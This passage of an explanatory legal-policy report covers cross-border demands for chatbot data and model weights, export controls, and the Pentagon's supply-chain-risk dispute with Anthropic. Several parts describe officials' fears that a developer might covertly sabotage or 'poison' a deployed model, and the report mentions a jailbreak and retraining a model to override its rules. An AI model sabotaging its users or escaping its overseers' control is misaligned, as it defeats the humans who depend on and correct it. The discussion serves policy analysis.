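The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets authorities in one member state send a European Production Order directly to a provider's representative in another. As under the CLOUD Act, the order applies wherever the data is stored. The provider has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. Authorities can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible extension of 30 days.

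A judge must issue or approve any order for the contents of messages, and the crime must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. If the suspect lives in another country or committed the crime elsewhere, the authorities must also notify the country where the provider has its representative, and that country can object. A provider that disobeys can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

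Whether the Regulation covers chatbots is slightly uncertain. It covers services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or process data for users if storage is "a defining component" of what they offer. A chatbot that saves a user's conversations, files and projects for years probably qualifies, while an interface that keeps no prompts after the model has answered probably doesn't. Group chats, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in late 2025, would qualify as a service that lets users communicate with each other.

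### GDPR Article 48

European law also restricts what a company can give to American investigators. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. An American warrant served directly on Harrow is not based on such an agreement.

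Article 48 preserves the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, so it is not an absolute ban on obeying such warrants, though companies sometimes describe it as one. Harrow could disclose a chat to save someone's life, for example. It could also try to rely on "important reasons of public interest", but EU or national law must recognise that interest, and an American prosecutor's wish to solve a crime may not be enough. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, expects a company to have both a legal basis for the disclosure and a ground for the transfer. The maximum fine for an unlawful transfer is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

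### How American courts weigh foreign law

A company that faces an American order and a foreign prohibition can ask the court to consider comity, the respect that courts of one country owe to the laws of another. The CLOUD Act created a special procedure for this, which gives a provider 14 days to challenge an order if the user is neither American nor resident in the United States and disclosure might break the law of a qualifying country. To qualify, a country must have an executive agreement with the United States and give providers a similar right to object.

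In other cases judges use a test from *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), a dispute over evidence about a plane crash. The Supreme Court listed five considerations:

- how important the evidence is to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether there is another way to get it;
- how much refusal would harm American interests, compared with the harm that disclosure would do to the foreign country's interests.

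Many courts also consider what penalty the company would realistically face abroad. The French companies in the 1987 case relied on a French law that makes it a crime to send certain evidence to foreign courts, but the Supreme Court held that such a law does not stop an American judge from ordering disclosure. Judges have since noted that France rarely enforces the law. In the best-known conviction, in 2007, a lawyer paid a €10,000 fine.

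Objections based on foreign law tend to fail under this test in criminal cases. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korea's finances. The banks said Chinese law required them to wait for a treaty request, and the Chinese government supported them. The court accepted that the laws conflicted but gave more weight to American national security and to China's poor record of answering such requests.

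### One user, two orders

Suppose a man in Lyon is suspected of defrauding pensioners in France and Texas, and he used Harrow's chatbot to draft his letters. A federal judge in Houston issues a warrant to Harrow in California for six months of his chats. A French investigating judge sends a production order for the same chats to Harrow's subsidiary in Dublin.

| | The Houston warrant | The French order |
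|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Stored Communications Act and CLOUD Act | e-Evidence Regulation |
| Law against disclosure | GDPR Article 48, unless another ground applies | The Stored Communications Act's ban on giving contents to foreign governments |
| Who resolves the conflict | An American court, using the comity test | A French court, using a similar test in the Regulation |
| Penalty for refusing | Contempt of court | Up to 2% of worldwide turnover |

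Harrow would probably lose a challenge to the Houston warrant. The CLOUD Act's special procedure requires an executive agreement, so without one Harrow would have to rely on the general comity test. Under that test, the request's limit to one account and the presence of victims in Texas would weigh against Harrow. Harrow could argue that prosecutors can ask France for help under a treaty, but prosecutors could answer that this is slow. They could also point out that there is no well-known example of European regulators fining a company for obeying an American warrant.

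The French order is more complicated because the Stored Communications Act forbids Harrow to hand over the chats if they are in California and the Act covers chatbots. Harrow has ten days to raise this objection. If the French judge insists, a French court must review the order, and Harrow does not have to comply in the meantime. The court would consider the suspect's ties to each country and the interest the foreign law protects. The United States has only a modest interest in protecting a Frenchman's privacy from a French judge, so the court would probably uphold the order.

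Harrow could have avoided some of this by keeping the chats in Frankfurt and letting its Dublin staff retrieve them. The CLOUD Act extended the duty of disclosure to data stored abroad, but it did not clearly extend the ban on disclosure in the same way. Harrow could therefore argue, using the Second Circuit's reasoning, that the ban does not apply to an Irish company handing over data from a German server. No court has decided this for chatbots.

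Investigators in the two countries could also cooperate. Once prosecutors in Houston have the chats, they can share them with France, so Harrow would not have to break either country's law to satisfy the French judge. Both governments would probably get the chats, and the conflict would mainly mean lost time and legal fees for Harrow.

### When moving weights is an export

Export controls are more relevant to model weights than Article 48 of the GDPR, which protects personal data. Nobody has shown that Article 48 would generally stop a developer from handing over weights. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as goods. Emailing a controlled file to Paris is an export, just as shipping a machine there is.

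An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. Under the rule on deemed exports, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If Harrow gave a French engineer in San Francisco a copy of controlled weights, it might need the same licence as it would to send them to France. According to the essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and the model's architecture together make up the whole working model.

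There is a decent argument that showing weights to a foreign inspector is not a deemed export. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can't readily understand, and weights resemble object code more than source code. Under past guidance, briefly seeing an item is also not necessarily a release, so an inspector who only glances at the file may not trigger the rule. But an inspector who takes a copy out of the country has exported it under any interpretation of the rules.

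Tech Policy Press notes that leading American developers typically host their models in the United States, so people abroad who use a model through an interface get access only to its abilities. There are exceptions, since AWS runs some Claude models in European data centres. When the model is hosted in the United States, Commerce's earlier advice is that this remote use is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of cloud software as outside the rules unless technology or source code is transferred.

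### The American control that nobody enforced

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the export control list in January 2025. The new entry, 4E091, required a licence to send covered weights abroad. It applied to closed models, whose developers don't publish their weights, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, it exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Each new open model could therefore have released some closed models from the control.

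Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before the deadline. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told officials not to enforce it. But such an instruction doesn't repeal a regulation, and the law firm Pillsbury later warned clients that the rule remained legally in effect.

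For eighteen months, a company resisting a foreign demand for its weights could have truthfully said that American regulations required a licence. But a foreign judge applying anything like the American comity test would then have asked what penalty the company faced, and it probably faced none.

The bureau finally repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists entry 4E091 among the repealed provisions. The replacement, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), focuses on chips and foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

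### The June letter and what applies now

In the meantime, Commerce had put export controls on two particular models through a letter to Anthropic dated 12 June 2026. This was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip-related exports to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the models. Anthropic could not distinguish foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

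Bloomberg published the letter four days later, revealing its legal basis. Commerce cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule about exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which does not obviously justify stopping a Canadian company from using a chatbot.

The letter also treated access through an interface as an export, which contradicts the three advisory opinions. Commerce's best argument is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This can extract some of the model's abilities without revealing its weights. Harvard Law Review answers that people can also laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. That answer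 seems right under the rules' present wording. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think Commerce doesn't already have that power.

*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter from two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process the statute sets out for identifying emerging technologies. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the controls, but Commerce withdrew them on 30 June, so the courts may now have no reason to rule. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos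 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce's announcement that neither model needs a licence any longer, even for deemed exports.

As of December 2026, no entry on the American export control list specifically covers model weights. A general-purpose commercial model is still subject to some rules that apply to almost all American software and technology.

| What the developer does | Is an American licence needed? |
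|---|---|
| Publishes weights for anyone to download | Normally no, because the rules exclude published software |
| Sends closed weights to a company or agency in France or Brazil | Normally no |
| Sends closed weights to Iran, North Korea or most companies on Commerce's blacklist, the Entity List | Generally yes |
| Sends closed weights to a military-intelligence agency in China or Russia | Yes |
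| Lets a foreign customer use the model through an interface | No, under Commerce's published advice |
| Exports a model named in an "is informed" letter | Yes, as far as the letter extends |

A model built for weapons or nuclear work may come under stricter rules. The Commerce Department could also change the requirements at any time by sending another letter, so the table may become outdated.

### China's draft list and Article 36

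On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that 23 of them concern AI. Of the 40, China would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. The 14 include the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

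The proposal covers putting a restricted model on servers abroad but not access through interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Commerce's advisory opinions made roughly the same distinction, but its June letter did not. The proposal also exempts technology that a company has already published as open source, which matters a great deal for China because many leading developers there release their weights.

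The list is still a draft, although some coverage, including the headline of Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, gave the impression that the controls were already in force. A duty to register some transfers in advance has applied since 16 October, as EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains.

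Since September 2021, Article 36 of a separate Chinese law, the Data Security Law, has forbidden anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese authorities' approval. The law defines data as any electronic or other record of information, so it covers weights as well as conversations. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to five million yuan, about $700,000, and lose its business licence if the consequences are serious.

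Article 36 covers data stored in China, while the CLOUD Act covers data a company controls, wherever it is stored. The two laws are therefore almost certain to conflict when a Chinese developer with an American office keeps its users' chats in Beijing. An American warrant could require the company to hand over the chats, but Chinese law would require it to get permission first. In 2019 an American judge held three Chinese banks in contempt for withholding records kept in China, which suggests that a judge would enforce the warrant.

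China has begun to oppose European inquiries too. In August 2026 its justice ministry found that the EU had exercised improper jurisdiction over Chinese entities in its foreign-subsidy investigation of the retailer JD.com (Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre, 2026). The ministry could raise the same objection if the EU's AI Office asked a Chinese developer for documents or weights held in China.

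### A foreign order for an American model

Export controls may not protect a developer from a foreign government's demands, even if the company can say that its own country forbids the transfer. Suppose the developer Harrow has an office in São Paulo, money in a Brazilian bank, and a copy of its model on rented servers nearby. A Brazilian judge is investigating whether someone secretly trained the model to favour a presidential candidate, and orders Harrow to hand over the weights as evidence.

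At present the argument fails, because Harrow normally needs no licence to send a general-purpose model's weights to Brazil. The November rule did add Brazil to the countries for which exporters need a licence for advanced chips, with an exception for American companies. A Brazilian agency might therefore have some trouble buying processors to run the model on its own machines, but that doesn't give Harrow a reason to withhold the weights.

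Harrow could ask Commerce to send it an "is informed" letter. The military-intelligence rule would be a poor basis for the letter because it doesn't name Brazil, but Commerce could try using its power over emerging technologies. The judge might give little weight to a ban that Harrow had requested. American courts are also wary of companies that seek out legal obstacles. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court was lenient towards a Swiss company that had tried in good faith to overcome the obstacle of Swiss secrecy law, but suggested that it would have been less lenient if the company had sought out that obstacle.

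A genuine licence requirement would help more. Wilfully breaking American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so Harrow's refusal would be credible. A judge who cared about comity might then accept an inspection in California instead. But Brazilian law would still require Harrow to obey, and Brazilian courts have enforced their orders against foreign technology companies. In March 2016 police arrested Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice-president, because WhatsApp had not supplied messages in a drug case. Another judge released him the next day. In 2024 the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes blocked X throughout Brazil and froze the accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls. X had to pay its fines and comply with his orders before it could return.

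The rented servers are an even bigger weakness. Police with a warrant can seize them, and export law does little to prevent this because Harrow hasn't sent anything to anyone. Encryption helps if Harrow keeps the keys in the United States, and American rules can treat handing over a key like handing over the file it unlocks. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so skilled investigators who gained access to a running server might still copy them.

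China's draft may protect its developers better in this respect. It would require permission before a company puts a restricted model on foreign servers, which would limit the number of copies that foreign police could seize. An American developer can do the same without a law by keeping its weights at home and serving Brazil through an interface, though its Brazilian staff and bank accounts would still be at risk.

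The government that imposes an export ban can also lift it. The US Commerce Department began lifting its controls on Anthropic's models after only two weeks, when it exempted selected organisations from the Mythos controls. In its letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on future releases. If the US government wanted something from Brazil, it could license the transfer of Harrow's weights in exchange, and Harrow could no longer cite the ban as a reason not to hand them over. A government can also defend a company without an export rule, as American officials did when they objected to Britain's secret notice to Apple.

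## Pressure on developers without a legal order

Without a legal order, a developer has a legal right to refuse a government's demand, but officials can still coerce it by using their other powers to penalize refusal. They can stop buying the company's products, press its customers to do the same, or threaten it with an unrelated regulatory power.

Refusing a government demand that has no legal order behind it can cost a developer far more than the Defense Production Act's maximum fine of $10,000. When Anthropic turned down a contract term that no law required it to accept, it estimated that the government's response could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone. Pressure also lets officials avoid arguing over whether a retrained model is a new product, because a developer that gives in is legally considered to have agreed.

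### Hard bargaining and retaliation

If the Pentagon tells Harrow that it will buy from a rival unless Harrow drops its ban on surveillance, it is bargaining hard, as large customers do. American law gives the Pentagon wide freedom to choose its suppliers. If Harrow refuses, it loses the sale but keeps its other customers.

The Constitution limits officials' use of public power to punish a company for its speech. The leading recent case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, wanted insurers to stop working with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment.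 Vullo could criticise the NRA harshly and enforce insurance law against anyone who broke it, but she could not use her power over insurers to suppress the NRA's speech.

An official who warned Harrow's cloud host that it would lose its military contracts unless it dropped Harrow as a customer might be doing much the same thing. Harrow would have to show that the official was punishing it for its speech.

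Companies that sell to the government also have some protection. *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) concerned a Kansas rubbish collector who lost his contract after criticising the county's commissioners. The Supreme Court held that officials may not end a contract in retaliation for speech on public matters, but judges weigh the contractor's rights against the government's interests as a customer.

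These cases protect speech, and declining to sell something isn't obviously speech. A developer that loses a contract because it refused a term therefore has a weak claim. The claim is stronger if the developer explained its refusal in public and can show that officials were punishing the explanation.

### What followed Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating in autumn 2025 over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The bans were only contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario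 Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act at the February meeting, he also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amodei refused his terms in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that period.

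About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts. This part of the episode most resembles *Vullo*, because it put pressure on Anthropic's customers. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

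The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began ending their use of Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the announcements meant for them.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the litigation.

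| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld 2–1 (25 September 2026) |

### The California ruling

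In California, Judge Rita Lin applied the usual test for retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

Government lawyers argued that the dispute was about a contract and involved no speech. Lin rejected this argument, citing *Vullo*. Amodei had argued publicly about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are matters of public concern even when they come up in a negotiation.

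Much of the evidence of the officials' motives came from their own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The Pentagon's only analysis of the risk was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, who had also been negotiating the contract. He wrote it on the first working day after Hegseth announced the designation, and counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against the company.

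The government's best reply was that it would have acted over the contract term alone, even if Amodei had said nothing in public. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years while giving the company a top-secret clearance, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. She also inferred that signing would not have protected the company, because the government feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. That inference is weaker, since officials could reasonably trust a supplier more once it had accepted their terms.

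Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems. It can change Claude's behaviour only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it. The government's lawyers then argued that the real danger was a future version that Anthropic had "poisoned".

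Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic and had violated due process by giving it no chance to answer the accusations beforehand. She also held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, so it protects a developer only from punishment beyond the loss of the customer.

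### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit decided the section 4713 case, No. 26-1049, four weeks later. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 law describes a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. Anthropic argued that these words describe hostile acts. The majority gave two of them neutral meanings, reading "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow something. It focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

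On that reading, the ability to shape a model before delivery is enough to create a risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority relied on restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One incident involved the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had treated it as a minor problem that Anthropic promptly fixed, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model.

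Anthropic's evidence about deployed models also mattered less in the D.C. Circuit. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that, at the hearing in May, Judge Katsas suggested setting aside the worry about a remote kill switch because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

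The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. It concluded that weighing the risks of new technology was a job for the President and the Secretary.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as a defence against "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor that can enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable would count as certain to "manipulate" its own product.

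The words "any person" support the majority, since Congress could have written "adversary" as it did in 2010. But Henderson's warning is hard to answer, because software licences routinely limit what customers may do and few people would call an ordinary licence sabotage. The main remaining safeguard is that the Secretary must find an exclusion necessary for national security, but courts are reluctant to question that judgment.

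The two rulings can be partly reconciled. Lin was also reviewing the president's order and Hegseth's boycott, where the evidence of punishment was strongest, and the statute in her case is worded more narrowly. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day over the same dispute, so the judges disagreed about why he acted.

The D.C. Circuit's decision affects developers other than Anthropic because the court treated trained safeguards as part of the risk. The Pentagon would have had a weak case for ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude, but it can now exclude a model partly because of what the model refuses to do. Any developer that wants military contracts therefore has a financial reason to remove such refusals itself.

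On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he failed to give the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

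### Both a risk and indispensable

At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", then threatened either to exclude it as a danger or to force Anthropic to supply it as essential. After the designation, the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. On 4 March, two days after writing his memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, by April.

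A product can be both indispensable and risky. A country that gets most of its gas from one supplier, for example, has good reason to worry about that supplier. If the Pentagon's complaint was that Anthropic might refuse to support a lawful operation, the Pentagon's reliance on Claude made the problem worse, and moving to other suppliers over six months would be a sensible response.

The explanation doesn't fit an accusation of sabotage. An official who believed that a company might secretly sabotage its software would hardly want six more months of it, or a new contract. Michael made this more serious accusation in his memo, so Lin was entitled to treat the Pentagon's behaviour as evidence that officials didn't believe it. Under the D.C. Circuit's definition, an unreliable supplier can qualify as a risk without being a saboteur, so the contradiction matters less.

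### Emil Michael's threat

In October 2026 Michael made a broader threat, promising to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Michael was by then a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and was responsible for the government's relations with developers.

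Emil Michael cited the June export controls on Anthropic's models as proof that the administration would act. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) relays his account that Anthropic refused to pull back a model after the government learned that someone had jailbroken it, and was under export controls within two hours. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that began when Amazon's researchers reportedly found the jailbreak and the company's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. It is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the finding.

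Export controls are well suited to this kind of pressure because the Commerce Department can impose them by letter, without a hearing. It withdrew the June controls before any court had ruled on them, so a weak legal argument was enough for them to cause harm. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary review of agency action that Lin used against the Pentagon, so a developer would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

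Whether the government could lawfully use export controls against a developer depends largely on what Michael means by cooperation. If a developer refuses to fix a dangerous flaw, the government has a legitimate reason to act quickly. Using the controls because a developer had criticised the Pentagon would probably be unlawful retaliation. A company that refused a contract term without public comment would have a weak free-speech claim, but it could argue that Congress did not create export controls to win contract disputes. Michael's interview might help such a company in court, since public threats were some of Anthropic's best evidence in California.

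### Who should set the limits

The litigation reflects a disagreement about who should decide what the military and intelligence agencies may do with AI. Those who would leave the decision to the elected government argue that it is accountable, since voters can remove a president and Congress can investigate a defence secretary, but neither can remove Dario Amodei. They also argue that existing law already limits what soldiers and spies may do, and that a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier's opinion. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic suggested at a December 2025 meeting that officials call it in real time to request exceptions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier taking on critical work while reserving control over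 lawful military uses.

Anthropic's side can answer that a company doesn't govern anyone by declining to sell. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer barred the use of its products in executions. States had to find other drugs or methods, but they kept their power to punish. A developer also knows things about its model that the customer may not. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. If he was right, "all lawful uses" would include some that are legal only because Congress hasn't yet addressed them.

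The best argument for having Congress write the rules is that a statute would bind every agency and supplier and would outlast both the administration and the contract. Each developer now negotiates its own limits, often in secret, and can change them when it needs the money. The Pentagon can change its internal policies just as easily. Rasser proposes a permanent agency to review the security of frontier models, with emergency powers designed by Congress. But Congress is slow, and someone has to decide on the limits in the meantime.

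The Pentagon could resolve the dispute about reliability by testing Claude and its rivals in realistic targeting exercises, comparing their mistakes with those of human crews, and showing the results to Congress. If the models mistook civilians for soldiers less often than the crews did, Anthropic would lose its practical objection, although it might still have a moral one.

Anthropic objects to what the law allows, so no such test would settle the surveillance question. Agencies can buy some kinds of data about Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to restrict this, but the Senate did not. A law requiring a warrant to buy such data or analyse it in bulk would remove much of the need for Anthropic's clause, since the uses it forbids would no longer be lawful.

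The Pentagon had other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal was far from a veto over military policy. If every leading developer refused the same use, a few executives would be deciding what the government could do, and the case for compelling one of them would be much stronger. At present it seems reasonable to let a developer decline, as long as it tells the customer in advance what its model will refuse, so that the customer can plan around those limits. The Pentagon has a good argument against hidden restrictions.

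Congress could write that distinction into section 4713 by requiring deception or hostile intent before officials can call a supplier a risk. The full D.C. Circuit could reach a similar result by adopting Henderson's reading. Either change would stop the Pentagon from using section 4713 against a developer for openly setting limits, though it could still buy from other suppliers.

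## What compulsion does to safety commitments

AI developers have usually told customers, regulators and the public how they protect their weights, which uses they forbid, how they train their models to behave and what they will publish about them. Legal orders or pressure can make a developer break any of these safety commitments. Developers wrote most of them with thieves, reckless users and competing companies in mind, and few cover what happens when a government has a valid order.

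### What the developers' policies provide for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. It contains no procedure for responding to an order to hand over or alter a model, but it lets Anthropic redact its public risk reports to comply with legal duties such as national-security restrictions. Under the policy, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with it, presumably including any deal with the Pentagon. An officer who found a compulsory order inconsistent with the policy could only advise the company to fight it.

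*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic tries to train into its general-access models. According to the document, regulation may legitimately influence Anthropic's decisions about Claude, but if someone steals the weights, Claude should stop supporting the new holder's attempts to oversee or correct it. A compelled transfer fits neither case well, because an agency that obtains the weights this way holds them lawfully but is not acting through Anthropic's decision-making process.

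Askell and colleagues suggest judging a use of power by whether the process is fair, whether courts, voters or others can check it, and whether it is done openly. A lawful but secret order might pass the first test but would do badly on the last. They also say that some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit their document, so a model built for an intelligence agency might follow different rules.

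OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations but doesn't mention legal orders or government customers. In the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards even during development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising this framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the first model to reach the "Critical" level, for cybersecurity, in September 2026. An intelligence agency would probably want a model like Astra, for which OpenAI has promised its strongest safeguards.

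OpenAI also publishes a *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules above any customer's. The September 2025 version prohibits using the models for mass surveillance. An agency with the weights and a capable training team could retrain the models to put the agency's rules first.

### Security after a transfer

Several developers measure their security against a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines each level by the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

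| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking units in most of their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The same units when the target is a top priority |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) recommends security levels from SL2, for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, to SL4, for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic thinks the whole industry will probably need roughly SL4 once models can replace scarce weapons experts, but it does not promise to reach that level if its competitors do not.

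States appear in these documents as potential thieves, but the protection against them is limited. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard must withstand (Anthropic, 2026). ASL-3 is the set of protections Anthropic adopted for models that could help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons.

A compelled transfer weakens the protection that security commitments were meant to provide, though it doesn't literally break most of them, because they concern unauthorised access and a valid order authorises it. OpenAI encrypts its unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access and keeps detailed logs. Anthropic's 2024 plans for ASL-3 included leaving fake weights as bait for intruders. None of these measures protects a copy on an agency's machines. The agency may have good controls,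 but the developer can't inspect its network, vet its contractors or find out how many backups it has made.

Giving an agency a copy of the weights increases the overall risk of theft if the developer keeps its own copy, even if the agency is very careful. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance of stealing the weights from Harrow in a given year and a 1% chance of stealing them from the agency. If the two risks are independent, the transfer raises the chance that at least one copy is stolen that year from 5% to about 6%.

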